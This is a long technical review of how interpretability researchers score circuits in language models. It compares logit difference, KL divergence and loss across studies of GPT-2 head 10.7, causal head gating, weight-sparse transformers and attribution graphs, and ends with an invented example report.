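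Copy suppression explains more where the head matters most. In the 1% of positions where removing the direct effect changed the output most, the score was 88.1%.

### Other heads pass much of the same test

McDougall and colleagues also ran the procedure on the other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest of the 36 heads, but many others scored above 50%.

This makes the 76.9% less impressive. A head can apparently keep half its effect under these restrictions without having copy suppression as its main role. With a baseline of 50% instead of 0%, head 10.7 would score about 54%. That is only an illustration, since the other heads' scores vary and some may also suppress copies to some extent.

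The check had two versions, one that discarded the positive components and one that kept them. A high score is less surprising in the second version, because a head that copies strongly predicted tokens into the output would also score well. The ranking is still evidence for the explanation, since copy suppression describes head 10.7 better than it describes any of its neighbours. But the percentage alone doesn't show how much of the head's behaviour is specific to copy suppression.

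### What determines the attention

The 76.9% figure also relies on the head's real attention weights. The test checks that the important tokens are ones the model already predicts, but does not require a prediction of how much attention each should get.

In a stricter variant, the researchers recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. This part reflects how strongly the model is predicting the token. The variant explained only 25% of the head's effect, even though the researchers did not restrict what the head then wrote.

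The worst failures often involved proper nouns. In these cases, the real head attended most to a capitalised word about nine times as often as the restricted one did. The researchers therefore let the head also use predictions of related forms of a word, and they fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61% on text they had not used for fitting. The improvement required about 100,000 fitted numbers, which describe how readily the head suppresses each token but not why.

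Even the adjusted version changed the output by at least 0.1 nats in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of these, the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think most of the failures are copy suppression that their calculation doesn't detect. That seems plausible, but they don't know what other information the head uses to direct its attention, and they call this the project's main limitation. The evidence for what the head does to a token is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when it does it.

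### The same ablation scored by loss

McDougall and colleagues also scored the original ablation by next-token loss. It preserved 82% of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45% when they took the absolute change at each position before averaging.

The head raises the loss at almost as many positions as it lowers it. These opposite changes cancel in the first score but not in the second.

KL divergence avoids this cancellation but gives little weight to improbable tokens. If the head doubles the probability of the actual next token from 0.01% to 0.02%, the loss falls by 0.69 nats, but the change adds less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. The ablation tends to remove such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts fairly strongly. This barely worsens its KL score but does worsen its score on absolute loss.

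### Harmful on one task, useful on average

Whether lowering a copied token's logit helps depends on how often that token is right. Suppose the model gives it a probability p, it actually comes next in a fraction q of such cases, and the head lowers its logit by δ. Then the average loss changes by

ΔL = qδ + ln[1 − p(1 − e^(−δ))]

With p = 0.5 and δ = 1, the second term is −0.38. If the copied token is right 30% of the time, the average loss falls by 0.08 nats. If it is always right, as "Mary" is on the indirect-object prompts, the loss rises by 0.62 nats and the logit difference falls by 1. The head can therefore worsen the model's predictions on every prompt in a narrow dataset and still improve them on ordinary text, provided the model would otherwise copy too confidently.

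Measurements of confidence support this. Most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated, while head 10.7 spreads them out. McDougall and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens when the head's direct effect is removed. They write that the model shifts from overconfident to underconfident, but their chart and explanation indicate that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing its effect would shift the model from slightly underconfident to overconfident. They also caution that better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying and not the reason the head forms.

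Suppression can also raise a two-answer score if it lowers the wrong answer's logit. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked the indirect-object task during the training of Pythia models. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name a higher logit on average than the correct name, with a mean logit difference of −0.75, because heads that copy the repeated name had developed before the head that later suppresses it. In the finished model, the logit difference was 3.79, and replacing the suppressing head's output with an average reduced that difference by 2.66.

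The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. At step 2,000, the low point for the names, the two names together had less than 4% of the probability, so which one the model preferred made little difference to its predictions as a whole.

Head 10.7 can look helpful or harmful on the same task, depending on the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its ending, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model gave the true answer on only 412 of 10,000 prompts. When heads 10.7 and 11.10 attended 10 times as strongly to the false answer, this rose to 5,274. But when the first sentence stated the truth, the same kind of change reduced the share of true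 answers to below 70%. The heads evidently suppress the answer given in the first sentence, whether or not it is true.

Wiegman and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, they describe such heads as regulators that penalise copying falsehoods and reward copying facts. The drop in true answers that Campregher and colleagues observed is hard to reconcile with the claim that the heads reward copying facts, at least for these two heads in GPT-2 small.

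### One head's share of the loss

An explanation of 76.9% of one head's direct effect accounts for very little of the model's loss. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3 nats per token on OpenWebText, and the chart in which McDougall and colleagues compare ablations of head 10.7 spans only 0.014 nats. A footnote gives the head's direct effect as more than 0.05 nats, which doesn't fit the chart, but even 0.05 nats would be less than 2% of the loss. When head 10.7 is ablated, head 11.10 takes over some of the suppression, so the rise in loss can understate what head 10.7 normally does.

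McDougall and colleagues did not find an equally clean example in larger models, although they saw signs of similar heads. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, cover many heads in less depth. They had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. For GPT-2 small, the best program for each head overlapped with the real pattern by 69% on average. Across three models, using programs for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16%, which adds about 0.15 nats to the loss. The programs replace only the attention patterns, so they don't explain what the heads write.

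These scores also need a comparison. For 95.8% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, another of the models, replacing heads with programs did at least as much damage as setting their outputs to zero, until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

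## Gated heads, weight-sparse models and attribution graphs

A target can also fall between two candidate tokens and the full distribution. Three methods published in 2025 use such targets: the text of a reference answer, the correct one of two completions, and the few tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability.

### A gate on every head

Worked solutions to maths problems have no natural wrong token to compare with the right one. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, therefore use ordinary next-token prediction. They multiply the output of each attention head by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 amounts to zero ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates G to minimise

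−Σ ln p(y | x) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over the examples in a dataset, where x is a prompt and y is the reference answer. The term ln p(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each computed over the whole vocabulary. The second sum runs over the heads and uses a clipped inverse sigmoid to push every gate gently towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative.

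Without this push, the gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from the result, they fit them again with a positive λ, which gives G⁺, and with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. A head's role depends on how its gate responds:

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
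| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | the answer becomes less probable |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | the answer becomes more probable |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | almost none |

These roles hold only for the text used to fit the gates. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small would probably count as interfering on the indirect-object prompts but facilitating on ordinary web text.

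The target also affects how many heads seem to matter. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on maths problems, compared with 25.6% on syntax questions and 27.4% on commonsense questions. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of maths. But the maths answers are written-out solutions, so the loss also covers the English and the notation. If a head lowers the loss on every token of a 200-token solution by 0.02 nats, removing it raises the total loss by 4 nats. Removing a head that raises the probability of the final number from 10% to 90% increases the loss by only 2.2 nats. A logit difference between two candidate results would ignore most of the first head's contribution.

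To test these roles, Nam and colleagues ranked the heads by each score and switched them off in order, starting from the gates in G⁺. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the answer, switching off irrelevant ones barely changed it, and switching off interfering ones raised it until none were left. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of ablation, although the gates were fitted to improve the same log-probability.

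Activation patching had identified heads involved in tasks such as giving antonyms or continuing abstract patterns, and these heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the others. This comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, because the fits often disagreed. On the syntax questions, between 68% and 73% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Many different sets of heads are apparently sufficient, so a single fit identifies one of several workable circuits.

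A contrastive version of the method comes closer to a logit difference. It subtracts the loss on a task to be forgotten from the loss on a task to be kept. For example, a prompt can ask for an antonym through ten worked examples or through an instruction. The answer is the same either way, so the objective depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. Heads that help equally with both, perhaps by supplying the antonym, tend to cancel out, much as a push towards both names cancels in a logit difference. (In the published formula the push on the gates cancels as well, so Nam and colleagues presumably apply it only once.)

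They fitted these gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. When the gates were meant to preserve learning from examples and remove instruction following, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The reverse worked less well, since accuracy with instructions, which the gates should have preserved, fell from 98% to 21%.

### Pruning to a loss of 0.15

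In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They looked for circuits on 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. One task is to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

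The circuits are much finer than those made of attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel through which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, Gao and colleagues learned which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss together with the number of nodes. They fixed the excluded nodes at their averages over the training data and adjusted the circuit's size until the task loss was 0.15 nats. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that predict code equally well.

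A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. But Gao and colleagues call the loss "task cross entropy" without specifying whether they compute it over the whole 2,048-token vocabulary or only the two candidates. They describe the tasks as binary, which suggests the two candidates but doesn't confirm it.

The two readings impose different requirements. As in the worked example, the loss over the whole vocabulary is the two-token loss plus −ln P, where P is the total probability of the two candidates. Since −ln P is never negative, any circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 over the whole vocabulary also reaches 0.15 or less on the pair. The smallest circuit for the pair therefore can't be larger than the smallest circuit for the full prediction, and it may be much smaller. The factor of 16 is less sensitive to this ambiguity than the absolute sizes, because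 it compares sparse and dense models under the same rule. It could still change if one kind of model needs more additional edges than the other to predict that one of the two candidates comes next.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this distinction to the end of the string. None of these parts detects that the string should end here, so if the loss covers the whole vocabulary, something outside the circuit must supply that prediction. One candidate is a table that adjusts every model's output logits according to the most recent token. Pruning doesn't remove this table. Whichever loss was used, the circuit explains the choice between the two quotation marks but not why a quotation mark comes next.

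Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's logits after pruning, because pruned circuits are often badly calibrated. If a circuit has a logit difference of 0.5 on every prompt, its two-token loss is 0.47. Multiplying its logits by about 3.6 lowers the loss to 0.15 without changing the circuit, so a circuit can meet the target with a much weaker preference than the model's own. If the shift can differ between tokens, it could also raise both candidates' logits together and bring P close to 1, so that even a loss over the whole vocabulary would mostly measure the choice between them. The target also requires only success at the task, so the circuit doesn't have to match the model.

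Other tests do concern the intact model. Removing a circuit's nodes from it severely damaged its performance on the task. Gao and colleagues also found that the model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause errors, and the unpruned model did start to close nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than a low loss.

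They also used the loss on all of the training text to check one part of their explanation of the string-closing circuit, that the attention head's query is the same everywhere. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant query therefore preserves about 82% of the query's effect on the full next-token loss. This supports that part of the explanation on ordinary code, but it doesn't evaluate the whole circuit.

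The choice of ablation also affected the scores. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced activations with those from the other prompt in a pair, which made good scores much easier to get. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the replacement activations supply the name and the circuit can omit the part that copies it. Averages over the training data don't supply the name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that causal scrubbing is stricter still and that their circuits don't fully pass it.

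### Low loss on a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, using both kinds of loss. The loss covered the whole vocabulary for sentences that continue with "he" or "she" to match a name. It covered only the two candidate answers for a simplified indirect-object task ("him" or "her") and for a choice between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks, but results were mixed on the punctuation task.

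Drori then changed the first task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 over the whole vocabulary. The unmodified task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. A low loss over the whole vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee that a circuit reflects the model, because the loss compares the circuit's output with a chosen answer. Measuring the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's would have exposed the problem. If the original model gives "he" and "she" 90% of the probability and the circuit gives them 5%, the divergence is at least 2.4 nats.

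The two-token loss could also be low for circuits that didn't behave like the original model. In the simplified indirect-object task, the pronoun has to match the first of two names. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 runs, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, whereas the original model gave it 81% on average, counting only the two pronouns. KL divergence on the pruning prompts might not have helped, since both strategies give the same answer there. The remedy is to test on prompts where the strategies give different answers.

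The model's final normalisation is part of the cause. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation enlarges what is left, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can have a strong effect. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

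Drori doesn't report both losses for the same circuit, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the choice of loss changes a circuit's size. Senthil Kumar's retrained models, discussed earlier, come closer to this comparison because each circuit has both a logit difference and a KL divergence, but the models are not weight-sparse in this sense.

The doubts about pruning don't necessarily apply to the sparse models themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights, including some from the models of Gao and colleagues and of Drori, instead of pruned circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable role, and this fraction was far larger than in dense models.

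### Tracing back from the likely tokens

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains one prediction at a time. The Anthropic team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a substitute model.

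For an 18-layer language model, the best substitute had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test is demanding because an error anywhere in the network can change the output. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. Matching the original on these prompts means predicting the actual next token, so the 50% doesn't measure whether the substitute also reproduces the original's mistakes.

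To explain a particular prompt, they correct the substitute by fixing the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original. Its logit difference recovered would be 100% and its KL divergence zero on every prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so neither measure can be used to evaluate it.

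The attribution graph shows how the corrected substitute computes its output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and a few possible next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues included the most likely next tokens until they covered 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and usually needed fewer than three. An edge's weight is the source's activation times its linear effect on the target, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input.

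The model assigns a probability of 65% to "basketball" as the completion of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One route through the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another starts at the name, raises "basketball" and lowers "football". A logit difference between the two sports would mostly capture the second route, because the first raises both. The graph contains both routes, so it covers why the model predicts a sport as well as why it predicts basketball in particular. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which is free software for drawing these graphs, selects tokens the same way by default. Users who want the narrower explanation can trace the difference between two logits instead.

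Ameisen and colleagues then compute each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With A as the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's overall influence is its average influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token with a probability of 65% therefore counts 13 times as much as one with 5%. As with KL divergence, unlikely tokens have little weight. But because of the absolute values, a feature that lowers a logit counts as much as one that raises it.

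### What the graph scores measure

Two scores measure how much of this influence passes through features rather than coming from error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error term, with each node weighted by its influence.

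Suppose that the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error terms, and that the features get 75% of theirs from the prompt and 25% from error terms. The replacement score multiplies the non-error shares along the route, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is their weighted average, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the features together, which gives (0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or 0.78.

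A real graph had similar values. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Its routes tend to have more steps, so errors can enter at more points.

The scores measure how much of the path to a known output consists of parts that people can try to interpret. The 0.61 therefore does not mean that the features recover 61% of the loss or of the logit difference. Measuring that would require removing the error terms and running the substitute again, as in the test that gave 50%. Simplifying a graph lowers the scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes had 0.70.

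Ameisen and colleagues did use the full output to check the influence values. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature from the original model and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. Influence predicted this divergence better than a feature's activation or its direct effect on the logits did. The predicted effects of features on each other also agreed fairly well with the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the corrected substitute and the original model in the same way, the two models' responses diverged more with each layer.

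Because an attribution graph fixes the attention patterns, it also leaves out the keys and queries that produce them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. In Redwood's tests, the textbook account of induction did worst on the keys and queries.

A transcoder can also match the model's behaviour while misdescribing the steps that produce it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small model that computes known logical functions. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gave the same results. No score based on the output would detect this, whether it covered two tokens or the whole vocabulary. Researchers can instead trace circuits through the model's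 own MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that these neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

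## Which target to choose and what to report with it

Most published advice favours logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree. Zhang and Nanda also prefer it, though they consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give newcomers the same advice and refer them to these two papers for details. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the three recommendations are not really independent.

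The advice is mainly about activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation at a time to find where a behaviour comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice of measure matters less when checking a finished circuit, because all measures should then agree. That seems too optimistic, since one of Senthil Kumar's circuits had a low KL divergence but recovered little more than half of the logit difference.

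### What favours logit difference

Logit difference suits the way a transformer builds its output. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so, apart from a constant,

LD = Σ c_i · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

where c_i is the vector that component i adds at the last position, u is a token's column in the unembedding matrix, and s is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. As long as s stays the same, a head that adds 1 to the logit difference does so whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on probability depends on the starting point. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

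This argument is weaker for whole circuits than for single heads, because removing most of the model can change s considerably, as it did for Drori's pruned circuits.

The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logit of every name. It affects the prediction but doesn't help choose between Mary and John, so they would leave it out of the circuit. They add that such a head can affect a score only if the ablation changes its output. If the corrupted prompt also calls for a name, the head probably behaves the same way there, and KL divergence won't detect it either. The choice of target therefore matters most with ablations that remove the general expectation of a name, such as zero ablation.

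Zhang and Nanda's main experiments compare logit difference with the probability of the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, they looked for the MLPs that recall facts, such as "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". They ran the model on a prompt about another landmark, restored the original MLP activations five layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Measured by probability, restoring activations at the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at the middle tokens, but by logit difference it had only 1.22 times the effect. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so which tokens mattered more depended on the measure.

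Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In one version of the indirect-object experiment, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most that much. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of 0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered the probability by 0.022 and missed the threshold. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was 0.0005, and neither negative head met the threshold.

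Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both heads. These are good reasons to prefer it to probability, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to KL divergence, which also detected both heads in the first version of the experiment.

### What favours KL divergence, and what it costs

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one, which helps when there are many candidates, as in the docstring task, or no obvious one, as in ordinary text. It also penalises a circuit that does better on the task than the full model, and it includes errors in the probability of every token.

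The drawback of KL divergence, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that it also tracks a lot of variation that the researcher may not care about. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns probability to "were", "in" and "that" as well as to "are" and "is". Some of these probabilities depend on grammar and some on how common the words are. A circuit that is meant to explain only the choice between "are" and "is" is penalized for errors in all of them. Closely matched corrupted prompts reduce this penalty, and splitting the divergence into its three parts, as in the worked example, shows how much of it concerns the claim.

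KL divergence can be hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) had this problem in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which studies how much language models rely on their written reasoning. They blocked attention from the answer to the prompt and measured the KL divergence from the normal answer. In a model trained to repair code, the result varied strongly and irregularly with the model's uncertainty, so it was a poor measure of how much the model relied on its reasoning. They now mainly use gradients.

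Their work is not about circuits, but a similar problem could arise there. If the model gives nearly all the probability to one token t, then

KL(M‖C) ≈ −ln p_C(t)

and a few prompts can dominate the average. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99.9% on each of 100 prompts. The circuit gives that token 99% on 99 of the prompts and one in a million on the last. The average divergence is about 0.14 nats, and 95% of it comes from the last prompt. An average of 0.14 could equally describe a moderate error on every prompt, so it is worth reporting percentiles too.

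Rounding errors are too small to matter for most whole circuits, but at half precision they can distort the ranking of single edges. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium at that precision, the usual code found 38% of the thousand most important edges, compared with 99.9% when they calculated the divergence directly from the logits. They recommend the direct calculation over the common practice of setting negative values to zero, which hides the error without correcting it.

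Using KL divergence as the target doesn't guarantee that a circuit will reproduce the model's mistakes either. Zhang and colleagues tested indirect-object circuits from three automated searches that used KL divergence. Under mean ablation, the circuits made the same choice as GPT-2 small on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. In a follow-up, they gave the mistakes half the total weight during the search. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

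Adding heads to the hand-found circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues restored omitted heads at particular token positions (63 head-position pairs) and tested the larger circuit on new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the prompts the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or a constant push towards the wrong name worked less well, so the omitted heads seem to partly cause the mistakes.

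### Should an explanation cover the noise?

Redwood Research prefers expected loss for causal scrubbing. It does not require a hypothesis to match the model's full output, because part of what a model does may be noise, and a hypothesis that had to reproduce everything would have to explain the noise too. In the extreme case, it would have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights.

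Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one always comes next. The model's logit difference is 3 on half of the prompts and 1 on the others, for reasons unrelated to the task. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 on every prompt captures everything except this fluctuation. It recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference, but its average KL divergence from the model is 0.06 nats. Its loss is 0.13 nats, compared with 0.18 for the model. The noise therefore affects loss as well as KL divergence, but leaving it out improves the circuit's loss.

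Readers of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argued about whether a hypothesis should be allowed to leave out random interference. One side said that reproducing it doesn't help if the aim is to explain why a model performs well on average. The other said that researchers can't know in advance that a fluctuation is harmless. A rule with no net effect on the test prompts could matter a great deal on different ones, and a hypothesis that omits it could lead to wrong predictions about how the model will generalise.

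Average loss also allows errors to cancel. In a comment on Redwood's work, a reader imagined a network that has learned to output sin x, scored against targets that are all zero. A hypothesis under which the network outputs cos x has the same mean squared error over a full cycle, 1/2, so it recovers 100% of the performance while getting nearly every output wrong. Redwood replied that the score should fit the question, so an explanation of why the network outputs sin x should be scored by how far its outputs are from sin x.

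Comparing the outputs directly would expose that error but can miss others. If two parts of a network each output sin x and a third outputs −sin x, a hypothesis that includes only one of the positive parts matches the network's summed output exactly. KL divergence has the same limitation, and GPT-2 small has both backup heads and heads that oppose the right answer.

The argument about noise is a good reason to report average loss when the claim is about average performance, but not to report it alone. It takes almost no extra work to compute the absolute difference on each token too, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

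### Narrow prompts

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an early researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those that researchers have tested. He worries that an explanation based on a narrow set of prompts may fail on those inputs. He compares this to describing proteins that compete to bind to something. A list of which proteins block which others in practice is simpler, but only a list of how strongly each protein binds predicts what happens in an unusual mixture.

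His worry comes partly from experience. In Anthropic's early days, in what he describes as a very casual investigation, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He saw interesting patterns at once, but they didn't hold when he returned to the full training data, where the same components did other things, often as their main role. He might prefer to study a small model trained only on the narrow task, because an explanation could then at least cover everything the model learned.

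One reply to Olah was that the standard account of induction heads also describes what they do on particular text. Olah partly disagreed because he thinks most induction heads mainly do induction. But one of the two induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied also does parroting, which they noticed only by looking at ordinary text.

Changing the target does not address Olah's concern. KL divergence on sentences about Mary and John covers every possible next token, but only for those sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow prompts to explore what each component does, and testing a finished circuit on a wider set that varies everything in the hypothesis. Even this wider set would normally stay within one task.

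### A short report on an invented circuit

The claim should determine the main target. Logit difference suits a claim about the choice between two answers, and KL divergence suits a claim about everything the model predicts on a task. Next-token loss is the natural measure for a claim about how a component helps the model predict text. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, because the ablation helps define the task.

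Researchers disagree about how much variation between prompts matters. Miller and colleagues treat it as a serious weakness, while *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes it as largely benign. The latter paper argues that the most extreme percentages come from small denominators and occur even when researchers search for a separate circuit for each prompt. Small denominators don't explain all of the variation, since the logit difference itself varied widely in Variengien's causal scrubbing test. Reporting the spread in logits avoids the problem with percentages and still shows how much the logit difference varies.

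Suppose that a model with 144 attention heads continues phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" agrees with the subject and "is" does not. A report on a circuit for this choice might look like this:

| Entry | Report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 14 heads, together with all the MLPs, make the model prefer the right verb, "is" or "are". The claim does not cover why a verb comes next. | The circuit explains the whole prediction. |
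| Prompts | 1,000 new prompts from ten templates, in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model prefers the right verb on 940. | The result applies to English sentences in general. |
| Ablation | All other heads produce the output they have on the paired prompt. Every connection among the 14 heads stays intact. | The test confirms particular connections between heads. |
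| Baseline | With all 144 heads ablated, the mean logit difference is −2.0 and the KL divergence is 0.80 nats. | A score of 0% means no preference between the verbs. |
| Answer-pair score | The mean logit difference is 1.4 for the circuit and 2.0 for the model, a normalised score of 85%. | The circuit's preference is 85% as strong as the model's. |
| KL divergence | 0.20 nats, of which 0.17 comes from how the circuit divides probability among other words. | The circuit reproduces 85% of the model's full output. |
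| Probability on the answer set | "Is" and "are" together get 30% in the model, 29% in the circuit and 30% in the baseline. | The circuit makes the model expect one of these two verbs. |
| Spread across prompts | The circuit's logit difference minus the model's is between −1.3 and 0.1 for the middle half of prompts, and below −3.0 for the lowest 1%. The circuit makes the model's choice on 93% of the 940 prompts the model gets right and on 27 of the 60 it gets wrong. | The circuit is 0.6 too low on every prompt, or accounts for most of the model's mistakes. |

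The baseline values follow from the design. Only attention heads move information between positions, so with all of them ablated the model predicts what it would for the paired prompt. Since both prompts of each pair are in the set, the average logit difference is the full model's with the sign reversed, and the two verbs keep their average probability of 30%. The circuit's 29% is therefore not evidence that the 14 heads make "is" or "are" likely.

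Readers can also calculate other scores from the raw values. The circuit's logit difference is 70% of the model's, and its KL divergence is 75% lower than the baseline's. The 0.17 nats from other words might come from pairs such as "was" and "were", which also have to agree with the subject. That would be evidence against a claim about agreement in general, but not against this claim, which covers only "is" and "are".
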